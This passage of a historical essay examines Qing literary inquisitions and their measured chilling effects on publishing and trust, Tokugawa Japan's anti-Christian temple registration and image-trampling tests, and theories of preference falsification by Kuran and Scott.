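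The emperor pardoned Zeng and Zhang, said that his descendants should not punish them either, and sent Zeng back to Hunan to work for an official in charge of public morals. He treated Lü as the greater criminal because Lü had supplied the ideas, even though Lü had died 45 years before Zeng wrote his letter. Before passing sentence, he had officials ask degree-holders throughout the empire what Lü deserved, and nearly all called for the harshest penalty. Qi Zhouhua, a student from Zhejiang who wrote in defence of Lü's family, went to prison. The near-unanimity is strong evidence that degree-holders conformed outwardly, but very weak evidence of what they thought of Lü.

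The sentence came at the start of 1733. Officials dug up and mutilated the bodies of Lü and his eldest son, beheaded another son, and sent the grandsons to the far north-east as slaves.

The Yongzheng emperor died in October 1735. Within months his son, the Qianlong emperor, had Zeng and Zhang arrested again and executed. He argued that his father had been free to forgive an insult to himself, but had rightly punished Lü for insulting the Kangxi emperor, Yongzheng's father. He said he now had the same duty to punish those who had insulted his own father. He also recalled *Great Righteousness Resolving Confusion*, which schools had been required to keep.

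Scholars learned from the reversal that an imperial pardon might not outlive the emperor who gave it, and that a required text could soon be forbidden. The reversal also ended the dynasty's experiment in public argument about whether Manchus could rightly rule, and when the new emperor later worried about the same question, he had the books collected.

### The Complete Library and the ban

Before the 1770s, officials mostly pursued authors and paid less attention to copies. Okamoto reports the historian L. C. Goodrich's view that shops and market stalls went on selling books even after the state had condemned their authors. Lü's works were an exception, since the Yongzheng emperor banned them as treasonous. Even so, a copy dated 1704 of a collection of old essays that Lü edited survives, with his name removed. General rules about print were aimed at fiction and theatre. A rule of 1724 set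 a hundred blows for anyone who sold or bought "dissolute romances".

More than 3,800 scholars worked on the Complete Library between 1772 and 1783. They catalogued over 13,000 titles, copied about 3,500 of them in full and listed some 6,700 more. They also had to decide which books to ban, and Bai and colleagues count 3,102 banned titles. Officials banned about 72 per cent of these for their content and the rest because the state had condemned the author, which made everything he had written illegal. Okamoto found that over ninety per cent of the banned books dated from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when politics, military technology and the outside world were widely discussed in print.

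The central government could not search private houses itself, so it had local officials collect books from families and send them to an editorial office in the capital, which decided what to ban. The number of books an official confiscated could affect his promotion, so officials searched eagerly and recruited local people to help. The court also held individual officials responsible for particular regions, and an official could suffer if a forbidden book turned up there later.

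The criteria for banning books were vague. Some bans are easy to understand, such as the one on *Record of the Northern Expedition*, which described battles against Qing troops at the end of the Ming. But the historian Wang Fan-sen, whom Xue and Koyama quote, found that officials could also ban a book for rash fortune-telling, for discussing military strategy, or for poems with too much anger in them. An author could offend by writing "Qing troops" instead of "imperial soldiers". Local authorities often searched for books that were not on the official lists, and neighbours used denunciations to settle private quarrels.

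Punishment was rare. Bai and colleagues estimate that the whole Qianlong reign had about a hundred literary inquisitions, compared with 3,102 banned titles. But people could be punished even if they had no part in writing or printing a book. In 1774, officials punished two distant relatives of the long-dead poet Qu Dajun, a Ming loyalist, for keeping his writings. Both had kept the books out of reverence, though one was a pedlar who could barely read and the other could not read at all.

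A publisher deciding whether to print a new chronicle of the Ming could not tell whether officials would object to it. He knew they probably would not, but if they did, he might lose his whole family. He could print medical handbooks at no risk, so he had reason to avoid history even if he thought prosecution unlikely. A clear rule would have frightened him less, because he would have known what he could safely print.

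The ban only partly succeeded in destroying texts. Of the banned titles, 1,783 survive and 1,319 have disappeared. Most Chinese printers used carved wooden blocks, which cost little to set up, and there were many small private publishers scattered around the country, so officials could not visit them all.

### Books that nobody banned

To measure the wider effect, Bai and colleagues used the fifty categories into which Chinese bibliographers had sorted books for about a thousand years. Authors and publishers knew these categories, which did not change in response to the ban. For each category, the researchers divided the number of banned titles by the total number of titles the project had collected. On average, officials had banned 12 per cent of the titles in a category, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Medicine and family genealogies were among the least affected.

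They then counted how many of their 161,007 titles appeared in each category in each year from 1662 to 1949. Their basic equation, slightly simplified, is

ln(titles in category c in year t) = β₁ × banned share of c (1773–1839) + β₂ × banned share of c (1840–1911) + β₃ × banned share of c (1912–1949) + a constant for c + a constant for t.

The constant for each category accounts for permanent differences, such as the greater popularity of poetry. The constant for each year accounts for anything that affected all publishing, such as a war. The remaining variation shows whether heavily banned categories fell behind lightly banned ones after 1773. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the bans. The data support this assumption, because the share of a category that officials later banned was unrelated to the category's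 trend in the eleven decades before the ban.

After the ban the categories diverged, and those with a banned share one standard deviation higher had about 18 per cent fewer titles published between 1773 and 1839. A simpler linear model gives about 15 per cent. The gap closed from the 1840s, and the estimates for both later periods are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The recovery began in places where the state had lost some control. About half the titles name their publisher, so the researchers could compare towns. Between 1773 and 1839, the chance that a town published anything in a heavily banned category fell by about 13 per cent, both in the towns that foreign powers later forced open to trade as treaty ports and elsewhere. After 1840 the treaty ports recovered strongly, while the decline continued in other places. The state's own presses did not return to the heavily banned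 categories until the dynasty fell.

The fall may have happened because writers lost the knowledge in the destroyed books or because they were afraid. Bai and colleagues mainly blame the chilling effect, for three reasons. Words from the titles of banned books make up only 2.3 per cent of all the words they extracted from titles, far too few to account for the decline. They also scored each title by how closely it resembled the banned books, and the less sensitive titles, about 85 per cent of the total, fell and recovered as well. Finally, categories in which most banned books disappeared followed much the same path as those in which the banned books survived. If lost knowledge had been the main problem, the first group should have suffered more lasting harm.

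Publishers seem to have done much of the avoiding. In fields where the banned share was one standard deviation higher, the number of publishers fell by 22 per cent, mostly because firms left and fewer new ones entered. Publishers also brought out fewer works in these fields by authors who had died before 1773, which self-censorship by authors cannot explain. Living authors held back too, and the books they did not write were still missing when the next generation could return to these subjects. Even after 1840, there were unusually few books in the heavily banned fields by people who had lived through the decades of the ban.

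The study's catalogue lists only books with at least one surviving edition, and 28 per cent of the entries lack an exact year. The researchers found that neither missing years nor missing editions were more common in heavily banned categories. The method compares categories with one another, so it cannot detect fear that reduced publishing equally in every category. It may also count some movement between subjects as loss, because some Qing scholars switched to the study of old words and texts for safety. Each switch widens the gap between dangerous and harmless fields without reducing the total number of books.

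The recovery was also less complete in content than in the number of titles. Bai and colleagues counted how many different words from the banned books appeared in new titles, and found that the number stayed below its expected level until 1911. Publishers returned to forbidden fields sooner than to the full range of forbidden topics. The study was still a working paper in late 2026.

### Fewer charities and less trust

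Xue and Koyama studied what happened to the communities where the victims had lived. Their main measure is the number of local charities, which ran orphanages and soup kitchens, supported widows and paid for the burial of the poor. Local gentry founded these charities, which needed people from different clans to cooperate. The charities had no political role and the Qing never banned them, so a decline would suggest that people had become less willing to work together.

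Inquisitions tended to happen in rich and well-educated prefectures, which already had more charities. (A prefecture was a district between the county and the province, averaging about 15,000 square kilometres.) Xue and Koyama therefore compared prefectures with similar populations, geography and earlier examination success. They followed the remaining 109 prefectures decade by decade from 1700 to the 1820s. In 1700 the affected and unaffected groups each had about one charity for every two prefectures.

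After its first inquisition case, a prefecture had on average one charity fewer, or 38 per cent fewer, than it would otherwise have had. The gap widened for four decades and then persisted. Charities still became more common everywhere, so the inquisitions slowed the founding of new charities and did not close old ones. By 1850 the average affected prefecture had 3.4 charities and the average unaffected one had 5.5. State-sponsored academies, which did not depend on local cooperation, showed no decline.

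Officials expected people to report suspects and punished some who did not, so any acquaintance could be dangerous. Xue and Koyama quote a Korean visitor of 1780 who noticed that Chinese scholars burned the records of even their most ordinary conversations. The number of people who became well known for scholarship, art or science was also 36 per cent lower among those aged between 15 and 30 around the time of a case. That effect later faded, perhaps because ambitious people turned to safer activities such as painting.

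The authors also looked for lasting effects in modern China. In a 2010 national survey, people in affected prefectures scored 0.18 lower on a five-point scale of trust in others, where the average was about 3.5. They trusted their own families as much as people elsewhere did. In the 1982 census, people over seventy in affected prefectures were about five percentage points less likely to be able to read, in a generation where only 15 per cent could.

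*The Literary Inquisition* (Koyama and Xue 2015), an earlier paper, explained the literacy gap differently. It argued that inquisitions discouraged men from studying for the examinations, and since candidates often worked as teachers, the next generation had fewer schools. The later paper attributes the gap to weak cooperation, which mattered because villages had to organize their own primary schools in the early twentieth century. Its best evidence is that the gap halved for people who went to school after the government centralized primary education in the 1930s, then widened again during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, when villages once more had to pay for their own schools. A shortage of teachers two centuries earlier would not easily explain these changes, although differences in village wealth might.

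Findings of this kind have attracted strong criticism. The economist Morgan Kelly, in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), pointed out that neighbouring places tend to be alike, so the regions where a historical event was concentrated can overlap by chance with the regions where trust is low today. Standard tests treat each place as a separate piece of evidence and so underestimate how likely such an overlap is. Kelly replaced the historical variables in published studies with meaningless artificial data that varied smoothly across the map, and found that it often explained modern outcomes as well as the real history did.

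Xue and Koyama partly answer Kelly's objection. They recalculated the uncertainty in the charity result while allowing for similarities between prefectures up to 500 kilometres apart, and the result held. They also found no sign that a prefecture's charities depended on how many its neighbours had. The charity study compares each prefecture with its own past, so permanent regional differences do not affect the result. The trust and literacy results lack this protection because they compare different places at one moment. Those comparisons are made within the same broad region, but they allow for correlated errors only inside a single prefecture. Kelly's objection is therefore much stronger against the trust and literacy results.

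The modern results also come from few places. Only 26 prefectures appear in both the trust survey and the matched group, and about 16 per cent of them had an inquisition. The trust finding therefore depends on four or five affected prefectures, and a local peculiarity in one of them could change it. The charity result depends on only about nineteen, because most of the 86 cases happened in places with no close match. Using the longer list of 180 cases gives a loss of similar size, but one that can't be clearly distinguished from zero. The paper attributes this to the longer list's vaguer definition of a case.

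To show that the inquisitions caused the literacy gap, they used each prefecture's distance from the old Manchu capital at Shenyang and from the nearest Manchu garrison. They assumed that emperors distrusted unfamiliar and poorly guarded places, which made cases more likely there, and that distance affected literacy in no other way. The second assumption is hard to defend over three centuries. This method also produced literacy gaps of 8 to 12 points, about twice the size of the gap in the simple comparison, so the distances may also reflect other influences on literacy. In a curriculum vitae, Xue (2026) still lists the study as a working paper, in a 2021 version under Xue's name alone.

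If the modern results are right, the inquisitions seem to have made people less willing to act in public without making them believe in the Qing orthodoxy. Respondents in affected prefectures were less likely to volunteer for local committees and more likely to say that people like them had no influence on the government. But they were also less likely to agree that multi-party systems were unsuitable for China, or that the country needed the wisdom of Confucius, whose teachings the Qing had used to demand obedience.

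Publishers could print Ming chronicles soon after they saw that officials had stopped searching, and many did after 1840. Charities also multiplied across China after 1840, as the state weakened. But the prefectures that had seen an inquisition did not catch up with the others, and the gap remained when the charity records end in the early twentieth century. Founding an orphanage with men from other clans required trusting them, and Xue and Koyama suggest that by 1840 parents had spent three or four generations teaching their children to be careful with outsiders.

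## Testing and registering believers in Tokugawa Japan

Qing officials usually searched for disloyal writing after somebody had denounced an author. The Tokugawa shogunate also relied on denunciation, but it eventually checked people nobody had accused. By the late 1660s, households throughout Japan needed a Buddhist priest to certify regularly that their members were not Christian. In parts of the southern island of Kyushu, people also had to step on a Christian image. The shoguns and regional lords built this system over about fifty years without an initial plan, mostly in response to particular scares.

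### Why Christianity alarmed the shogunate

Nosco (1993), in *Secrecy and the Transmission of Tradition*, estimates that perhaps two per cent of the population had converted to Christianity by 1614. That matches the usual figure of 300,000 converts if Japan then had about 15 million people. But many of them lived in Kyushu, where several lords had converted and encouraged their subjects to do the same. In 1580 one of these lords gave the port of Nagasaki to the Jesuits, the Catholic order that had begun the mission.

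Some converts destroyed temples and shrines, and the Jesuits gave Christian lords money and weapons. De Raat adds that Japan's rulers had recently defeated Buddhist leagues strong enough to obstruct the country's unification, so they had reason to distrust any powerful religious organisation. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered the missionaries to leave in 1587 and executed 26 Christians at Nagasaki ten years later. He told the Spanish governor in Manila that he feared the missionaries would break up the country. Portuguese Jesuits and Spanish Franciscans accused each other of telling him that missionaries prepared the way for conquest.

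In 1612 a scandal implicated two Christians close to the government. Okamoto Daihachi, who worked for one of the shogunate's most powerful men, had taken a large bribe from the lord Arima Harunobu in return for a promise to recover the Arima family's lands. When this came to light, Okamoto accused Arima of plotting to murder the prefect of Nagasaki. The shogunate banned Christianity in its own territories that year but took no action in Nagasaki, the most Christian city in the country.

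The national ban came on the evening of 31 January 1614. Some books date it to 1613, because the Japanese year had not yet ended. Tokugawa Ieyasu, the founder of the dynasty, had formally retired but still made the important decisions. He told the Zen monk Sūden to write an edict expelling the missionaries, and Sūden finished it overnight. *Sûden's Anti‑Christian Edict* (Kouamé 2020) translates the text. Sūden called Japan the land of the gods and of the Buddhas, and accused the Christians of wanting to "overturn the government of our country and take it over".

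Sūden's one concrete complaint about Christian worship was that believers bowed to people whom the state was punishing. A few months earlier, Christians in a Kyoto crowd had knelt before the body of an executed man. Public executions are meant to frighten onlookers, so a group that honoured the condemned was a practical problem for the government. Sūden did not argue against Christian doctrines such as the resurrection.

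Kouamé doubts that hostility to Christianity explains the timing. Three months before the edict, Ieyasu had let an embassy sail for Mexico and Europe to seek, among other things, a Franciscan bishopric in north-eastern Japan. He was also preparing to fight Hideyoshi's son, Hideyori, whose followers in Osaka castle included some Christians, and he needed lead and cannon. The English had opened a trading post two months before the edict, and Ieyasu later used English and Dutch guns against the castle. Kouamé suggests that Ieyasu attacked the Catholic missionaries to please these Protestant traders, who were rivals of Spain and Portugal.

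This hypothesis rests mainly on the order of events, and the English and Dutch would probably have sold Ieyasu lead anyway. But it helps explain why he did so little to enforce the ban after announcing it.

### From executions to renunciation

A separate order, written three days before Sūden's, required officials to gather the missionaries at Nagasaki, destroy churches and make believers renounce the faith. About a hundred priests and brothers sailed for Macao or Manila in November 1614, but some thirty Jesuits were still working in Japan over the next few years. Kouamé finds only 282 Japanese victims in missionary reports for 1614 to 1620, and no foreign missionary died for the faith until 1617, after Ieyasu's death.

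Enforcement depended on the local lord. Matsukura Shigemasa, who took over the Shimabara peninsula in 1616, left its Christians almost undisturbed for nine years, and six Jesuits were living there in 1623. One of them explained that Catholics paid their taxes without complaint. Nogueira Ramos finds this plausible because Shigemasa needed steady income to build a castle town, and peasants often ran away from lords who treated them badly. In December 1625, officers arrested three Jesuits on his land, along with their helpers and hosts. Shigemasa could no longer pretend not to know, and persecution over the next eight years killed about a hundred people from Shimabara.

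Meanwhile, the shogunate had begun to execute Christians in large groups. It killed 52 lay people in Kyoto, 55 missionaries and helpers at Nagasaki in 1622, and 50 missionaries and lay people in Edo in 1623. MLIT's *Despite Forced Conversion to Buddhism, Many Hidden Christians Maintain Their Faith* lists 75 missionaries and more than 1,000 Japanese Catholics executed from 1617 to 1644. By these figures, the government executed roughly one person for every 300 Christians in Japan in 1614.

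Officials noticed that watching a martyrdom strengthened the faith of other Christians, so they stopped letting believers attend. De Raat describes how they came to prefer renunciation, which removed a believer from the community without creating a martyr. Christians who renounced the faith went free and returned to the fields, which mattered because most Japanese Christians were farmers. Former missionaries were even more useful, since they could use their knowledge of Christianity to argue against it. The most famous was Cristóvão Ferreira, a Portuguese Jesuit who sent long reports on the persecution to his superiors, renounced his faith under torture in 1633 and then worked for the authorities.

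Officials used torture to get these renunciations. According to MLIT's *The Nagasaki Magistrates' Special Mission to Eradicate Christianity*, Mizuno Morinobu, the shogun's magistrate in Nagasaki, ordered the city's residents to renounce the faith in 1626. He drove those who refused out of their homes and, copying Shigemasa, had people tortured with scalding water at the Unzen volcanic springs. Takenaka Shigeyoshi, who succeeded him in 1629, used even harsher torture.

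In Shimabara in 1627, officers had village heads list the Christians. The officers concentrated on the heads themselves and the lord's retainers because they expected ordinary villagers to follow these men. They usually left women and children alone. Buddhist monks had little or no part in this campaign, but two or three years later villagers had to give the monks land and houses, entrust them with funerals and worship the Buddha in their presence.

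### The Shimabara revolt and Inoue Masashige

In 1637 peasants in Shimabara and the nearby Amakusa islands rebelled. MLIT's *The Shimabara Rebellion and the Ban on Portuguese Ships* attributes the revolt to famine and the despotic rule of Shigemasa and his son Katsuie. The leaders were Christian village heads who had once served Christian lords as warriors and had become farmers after the ban on Christianity. They and their followers occupied the disused Hara Castle and fought under a flag showing the Eucharist.

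Estimates of the number of rebels range from a little over 20,000 to 40,000. The shogunate lost its first commander in a failed assault, then sent a much larger army and cut off the castle's food. By the end the defenders were throwing pots and stones. The army beheaded the survivors, including women and children. Tamamuro (2009) writes in *The Development of the Temple-Parishioner System* that roughly 124,000 men died on the government side, but that figure is almost certainly the size of the whole army, which MLIT puts at 120,000.

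It is hard to say how far the revolt was about religion. A chronicle written from the shogunate's side claims that the rebels killed people who refused to join and gave treasure to those who did. If so, many of the rebels may not have been believers, though the chronicler had a motive to say this. The government treated the rising as a Christian revolt from the start, but it also beheaded Katsuie for misrule, so it did not blame religion alone.

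In October 1638 the shogunate put up notice boards throughout Japan that offered 200 silver coins for exposing a priest, 100 for a junior missionary and 30 or 50 for an ordinary Christian. Tamamuro calculates that 200 coins would have bought about twenty years' rice for a family of four. Christians who renounced the faith and named others would receive a pardon and the money. The following year the shogunate banned Portuguese ships, which it suspected of smuggling in missionaries.

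Tamamuro believes that many Christians informed on one another because of these notices, although no surviving document records a payment on this scale. Nogueira Ramos points out that people denounced only a few hidden communities up to 1873. Both may be right. The early informers could name people they had worshipped with, whereas in a later village where nearly everyone was Christian, an informer would have been betraying family and neighbours.

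The third shogun, Iemitsu, put Inoue Masashige in charge of the campaign nationwide. Nogueira Ramos dates Inoue's supervision from 1638, while Tamamuro dates his appointment as investigator of religion to 1640. Iemitsu thought the work important enough to promote Inoue to lord. A 1643 law made being a Christian punishable by death, and a special prison for suspects opened in Edo three years later.

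Even so, Inoue could only urge the lords to inspect their subjects. He complained that some of them made everyone swear an oath and join a temple, then stopped inspecting for a year or two. He thought it obvious that many Catholics were hiding in such places.

### Patchy inspection until the 1660s

Inoue's complaint fits the work of the historian Ōhashi Yukihiro, which Nogueira Ramos summarises. Ōhashi compared religious inspection in 44 territories of the shogun and regional lords, from the far north of the main island to southern Kyushu. In the 1620s and 1630s only a few of them inspected their subjects' religion. They did so irregularly and generally used officers, not Buddhist monks. In the 1640s and 1650s, after the revolt, a majority used the clergy to carry out inspections. The system did not cover the whole country until the 1660s.

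Some general accounts date this much earlier. De Raat, for example, writes that the whole population had to register with a temple by the 1630s. The shogunate may have wanted this, and some places did require it. Officials probably compiled the first temple register in Nagasaki in 1616, and the oldest surviving family register dates from 1634. But each register is evidence only for the place it covered. Ōhashi's comparison is better evidence for the whole country, although its 44 territories are a modest share of the 260 or so domains.

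The change in the 1660s followed three discoveries. In 1657 officials found a community of hidden Christians in the Ōmura domain, north of Nagasaki, where the ban had been in force for more than forty years. They arrested 608 people and beheaded 411. They found more hidden Christians in Bungo, in eastern Kyushu, in 1660, and in Owari, hundreds of kilometres away in central Japan, in 1661. The Owari discovery must have been especially worrying, because it showed that inspecting a few Christian strongholds would not be enough.

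In 1660 the shogunate ordered parish temples and groups of five neighbouring households to investigate anyone whose religion seemed suspect. From 1664 each domain had its own magistrate to search for Christians and compile a register every year.

### How a household proved that it was not Christian

Temple registration began as a test for former Christians. When the ban on Christianity reached Kokura, a domain in northern Kyushu, its lord, Hosokawa Tadaoki, sent orders from Edo to his senior retainers. His officials captured 2,047 Christians and demanded four documents for each person who gave up the faith: a vow signed by the convert, a statement from fellow villagers and another from village officials vouching for the conversion, and confirmation from the head of a local temple that the convert had become a parishioner. One Zen temple took in nearly 656 of these converts. Tamamuro describes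 the Kokura certificates as the earliest to survive.

Officials later demanded the same proof from people who had never been Christian. Tamamuro describes a register made in 1665 in Chitsushima, a village in the Odawara domain west of Edo. The register and the laws of those years show how the procedure worked for an ordinary family.

The family first needed a temple. Many commoners had never belonged to one, since temples had long served mainly the wealthy families who paid for them. Many of Japan's roughly 65,000 villages had no suitable temple. Buddhist schools quickly turned local chapels into temples and installed priests in them, some of them former wandering preachers with little training. Nearly seventy per cent of today's temples date from this rush. Most families joined whichever temple was nearest.

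The head priest then certified that each member of the family was not Christian. This was a risk for him, because the authorities could summon him to defend any parishioner they suspected. In Chitsushima, the village head and the family's group of five households also had to answer for an accused villager. Both men and women received certificates, although the register of 1665 concentrated on servants and villagers over fifteen.

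Village officials combined the certificates into a register for the domain. The registers recorded each person's religion, the make-up of the family, tax details and whether anyone was descended from Christians. Officials compiled them every year under the rules of 1664. A family needed new certificates whenever somebody married, was adopted or moved away. In Chitsushima, people had to declare a relative's conversion from Christianity no matter how long ago it happened.

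The checks continued after death. A Chitsushima family that wanted to hold a funeral at home instead of at the temple had to report it to avoid suspicion. After the arrests of 1657, Ōmura required villagers to show every corpse to the Buddhist clergy before cremation. Villagers there also had to clean the local shrine and take part in its festivals.

The fee for a certificate averaged ten to twenty *mon*, or copper coins, per person, but anyone without a certificate could not lawfully go on living in the village and would fall under suspicion of a crime that carried the death penalty. The five-household group could share the punishment for hiding a Christian, so neighbours had a strong reason to make a stubborn family comply before any official heard of it. Some people also had to promise to report others. In 1635 two men living outside the gate of a Kyoto temple signed a statement that they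 would report Christians, even their own parents or children.

The certificate required almost nothing in the way of belief. The priest did not have to examine anyone on Buddhist teaching.

### The image-trampling test

Officials used the image-trampling test to examine suspects directly, whereas a temple certificate relied on a priest to vouch for the person. De Raat describes the test as the only method that officials carried out themselves, without depending on informers or temple records.

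Sources disagree about when the treading test began. MLIT states that Mizuno introduced it at Nagasaki in 1628. Popular accounts, such as *Fumie* on the Catholic website uCatholic, give 1629. *Kami Fumi-e* (Montanari, Colomban and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions held every year throughout Japan from 1688. The test must have started earlier than that, because Inoue described women's reactions to it before 1660, and the woman from Hasami whom officers questioned in 1645 had trodden on a Christian object about ten years earlier.

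The dates conflict less if they refer to different practices. Officials at Nagasaki probably began testing suspects in 1628 or soon after, and the regular ceremony for whole communities came later. According to de Raat, trampling became a recurring ceremony only in Kyushu, and officials elsewhere usually tested a person once, on suspicion. This casts doubt on the claim that yearly sessions took place all over Japan. When people had completed the ceremony, Kyushu officials stamped their names in the household register, so one document recorded both their temple and the test.

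Anyone who refused or hesitated faced arrest and torture. The torture was again usually meant to make the person renounce the faith, and a suspect could end it at any moment by stepping on the image.

The first images were devotional objects that officials had confiscated from Christians. They nailed small European medals to wooden boards for people to tread on. These wore out, and in 1669 a Nagasaki magistrate ordered twenty brass plates from a local metal founder, Hagiwara Yūsa, according to MLIT's *The Age of Hiding*.

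De Raat compared three surviving images of the Virgin Mary with a rosary. On a European medal, the rosary surrounds the whole scene, and the Virgin hands another to a kneeling saint. The brass copy keeps both rosaries but simplifies the landscape. On a later plate, now in Leiden, the outer rosary is missing and the one in the Virgin's hand is no longer recognisable, which suggests that the maker did not know what it was. Such changes were awkward for officials, because the test could upset secret Christians only if they recognised the picture as holy.

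Museums also own paper prints that supposedly served the same purpose. Montanari and colleagues analysed four of them and found chromium in the paper of the most common type. Japanese paper-makers did not use chromium widely until the twentieth century, so prints of this type are souvenirs made for collectors of Christian relics.

The Nagasaki magistrate ended the test in 1858, after about 230 years, although the ban itself remained in force.

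### A census and a source of income

Officials found few Christians after the 1660s, but they kept compiling the registers. De Raat concludes that by the 1670s the system had become a way to monitor and regulate the general population. A lord could use the registers to see who lived in each village, who had married or moved, and which households owed tax. No earlier record had covered ordinary people so fully, and modern Japanese family registers developed partly from this practice.

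Some officials continued to look for Christians among the descendants of known believers. Mino's *Anti-Christian Policy in its Working* studies this surveillance in the domain of Usuki in eastern Kyushu, where a person could be watched because of a grandparent's religion. Local officials there had to produce particular documents at different moments in the descendants' lives.

Before the ban, a family that disliked its priest could stop supporting him. Afterward, it needed him to certify that it was not Christian, so it risked more by displeasing him, and he could press it to pay for more. Temples had encouraged ten memorial rites for each dead person, then thirteen, and by 1700 many insisted on fifteen, the last of them 33 years after the death. They also required parishioners to put up gravestones.

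Some temples supported these demands with a document called *Terms of the Parishioner Guarantee*. It is written as a shogunal law of 1613 and treats neglect of the parish temple as a sign of heresy. Historians generally regard it as a forgery because it names Buddhist groups that the shogunate banned only decades later. Priests could evidently use the fear of Christianity to support their demands even where no Christians lived nearby. *Danna ukeai no okite* (Sobczyk 2018) examines the document's role in relations between temples and parishioners.

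The shogunate disliked some of these results. It worried that poorly trained priests were exploiting their parishioners and that temples had grown more powerful than village officials. It regulated priests' training, ranks and marriages, and began to recognise people's right to choose their own temple. Some lords were more drastic. Tokugawa Mitsukuni in the Mito domain and Ikeda Mitsumasa in Okayama destroyed nearly sixty per cent of the temples on their land and forced many monks out of the clergy.

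Ikeda still had to prove that his subjects were not Christian, so Okayama turned to Shinto, the worship of Japan's native gods. *Shinto Certification and Religious Differentiation* describes this as a variant of temple registration in which people obtained their certificates through Shinto instead of Buddhism. These certificates were adequate for an official who only wanted to know that nobody was a Christian, though hardly for one who wanted to turn people into Buddhists.

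### What the system was for

Historians disagree about whether the government was trying to control belief, keep public order or strengthen its own authority. They disagree partly because they study different things.

In Tamamuro's account, the government first used Buddhist temples to find and convert Christians, then required everyone to belong to a temple, and the temples turned this tie to their own advantage. He emphasises the fear of exposure and concludes that commoners in this period had no right to choose their religion. That is true in that they had to belong to a temple, but it is compatible with wide indifference to doctrine, since Tamamuro also finds that most people chose a temple because it was close.

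Hur (2007), in *Death and Social Order in Tokugawa Japan*, gives more weight to public order. He studies the customs that bound each family to one temple for its funerals and memorial rites, and finds that they became an effective tool for controlling the population even though they had no legal status. This is compatible with Tamamuro's view that the temples' role had a legal basis in the order of 1660, because that order told temples to investigate people's religion but did not tell families to pay for fifteen memorial rites. The certificate was a legal duty, while the lasting relationship that grew up around it was mostly a custom, which families kept to because they needed the certificate.

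Hur also argues that the arrangement helped Buddhist institutions survive, which may explain why it needed little pressure from the government. The government had to threaten Christians, but priests already wanted to keep parishioners who paid them.

Others think the campaign itself was politically useful. In *Ideology and Christianity in Japan*, Paramore traces anti-Christian ideas from the ban to the end of the nineteenth century and argues that they did much to shape the state's political ideology. An enemy who threatened the gods, the Buddhas and the government helped define what the rulers were defending. Sūden had already written in 1614 that heaven would censure the rulers if they failed to suppress the Christians, which made persecution part of the Tokugawa claim to rule. A popular story about sinister, half-human foreign priests, first published in 1639, circulated under various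 titles for 250 years, though most of its readers can never have met a Christian priest.

Paramore's argument explains why rulers and writers kept returning to Christianity after it had stopped being dangerous. It explains less about the registers, because a state can denounce an imaginary enemy without requiring records from every village. De Raat, drawing on *Anti-Kirishitan Surveillance in Early Modern Japan*, connects the two by arguing that the policy was meant to centralise the government's power, remove possible threats and secure compliance, but never to control belief. The government treated disobedient Buddhist groups in much the same way.

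Tokugawa officials did try to find out what people privately believed. They designed the image-trampling test to detect hidden faith. Outward conformity did not satisfy Inoue, the official in charge in the 1640s and 1650s, who worried about Catholics who had already sworn oaths and joined temples. He and his superiors may have cared about private belief only because they feared another revolt like Shimabara.

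The argument fits the later period much better. After 1638 the hidden Christians never rebelled again, and inspectors who found their villages orderly had little reason to look further. Village heads still needed the registers to keep track of households and taxes, and priests still needed the income. Both could renew a parishioner's certificate each year without knowing what the parishioner believed.

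## Outward conformity and private belief among the hidden Christians

In some villages around Nagasaki, many of the people Buddhist priests certified every year were secretly Christian, and their descendants were still Christian in the 1860s. In most of Japan, the converts' descendants became ordinary Buddhists. The economist Timur Kuran and the political scientist James Scott each have theories of how people hide their views from the powerful, which help to explain the difference.

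### Two theories of pretence

Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification* quotes Timur Kuran's definition of preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A person's private preference is the one they would express without social pressure, and their public preference is the one they convey to others. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran gave the example of a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who pretended to be a Christian for fear of the Inquisition. A Japanese Christian who registered as a Buddhist was in much the same position.

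Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, put the idea into a model. Positions run from 0, full support for the government, to 1, full support for the opposition. A person whose private position is x and who publicly takes position y gets a total benefit of

V(y) = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

R is the reward or punishment for a person's public position, and it improves as more people take the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as the gap between x and y grows. People conform when avoiding punishment matters more to them than being honest. If a small event leads a few people to speak out, speaking out becomes safer for the next person, and a government that looked secure can fall quickly. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran wrote that East Europeans who hid their dislike of the regimes that fell in 1989 had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an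 uprising.

Scott's book *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* distinguishes the public transcript, the open dealings between the powerful and their subordinates, from the hidden transcript, which he defines as "discourse that takes place 'offstage,' beyond direct observation by powerholders" (quoted in the essay *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, 2009). Slaves, for example, could speak angrily in their own quarters but had to be polite in front of their masters. In *The Journal of Resistance Studies' Interview with James C Scott* (Vinthagen, 2020), Scott said that quiet resistance depends on collusion among people in the same situation who generally don't betray one another.

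In Kuran's model, each person decides alone and must guess what others privately think, whereas in Scott's account subordinates know one another's views and deceive only the people above them. Scott also held that people who show respect in public do not come to believe their own performance. Kuran's 1989 model likewise treats private preferences as fixed, but Kuran (1993), in *The Unthinkable and the Unthought*, argued that when people misrepresent their beliefs, public discussion becomes poorer and their private understanding eventually suffers.

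### The woman from Hasami

The woman who told Ōmura officers in 1645 that her heart was still Christian is one of the few ordinary believers of the time whose words survive, though only in the officers' record. In the rest of her statement, which Nogueira Ramos translates, she admitted hiding many Christian objects, including wooden statues. She said she had shown one statue to a woman called Otaku and knew of nobody else with "a Christian heart". She added that she would have nothing more to say even if the officers tortured or killed her.

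Taken at face value, her statement fits Kuran's theory well. She had conformed for at least ten years and trusted only one person in that time. But she had good reason to lie about how many people she had trusted. If other Christians in Hasami knew about her statues, she was protecting them, and Scott's theory describes her better. Either way, those years of outward conformity had not changed what she thought she believed.

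She had also gone further than the missionaries allowed. In a guide written around 1620, the Jesuits told Christians that they could flee, hide, conceal religious objects and keep quiet about their faith if nobody asked. They could behave as if they had no particular religion, but not like non-Christians. Some tried to stay within these limits. When the authorities made Christians in Shimabara gather in front of Buddhist monks around 1630, a minority worshipped the Buddha and most stayed silent. Kuran's model leaves out this kind of compromise, because he assumed for simplicity that everyone publicly sides with one party or the other.

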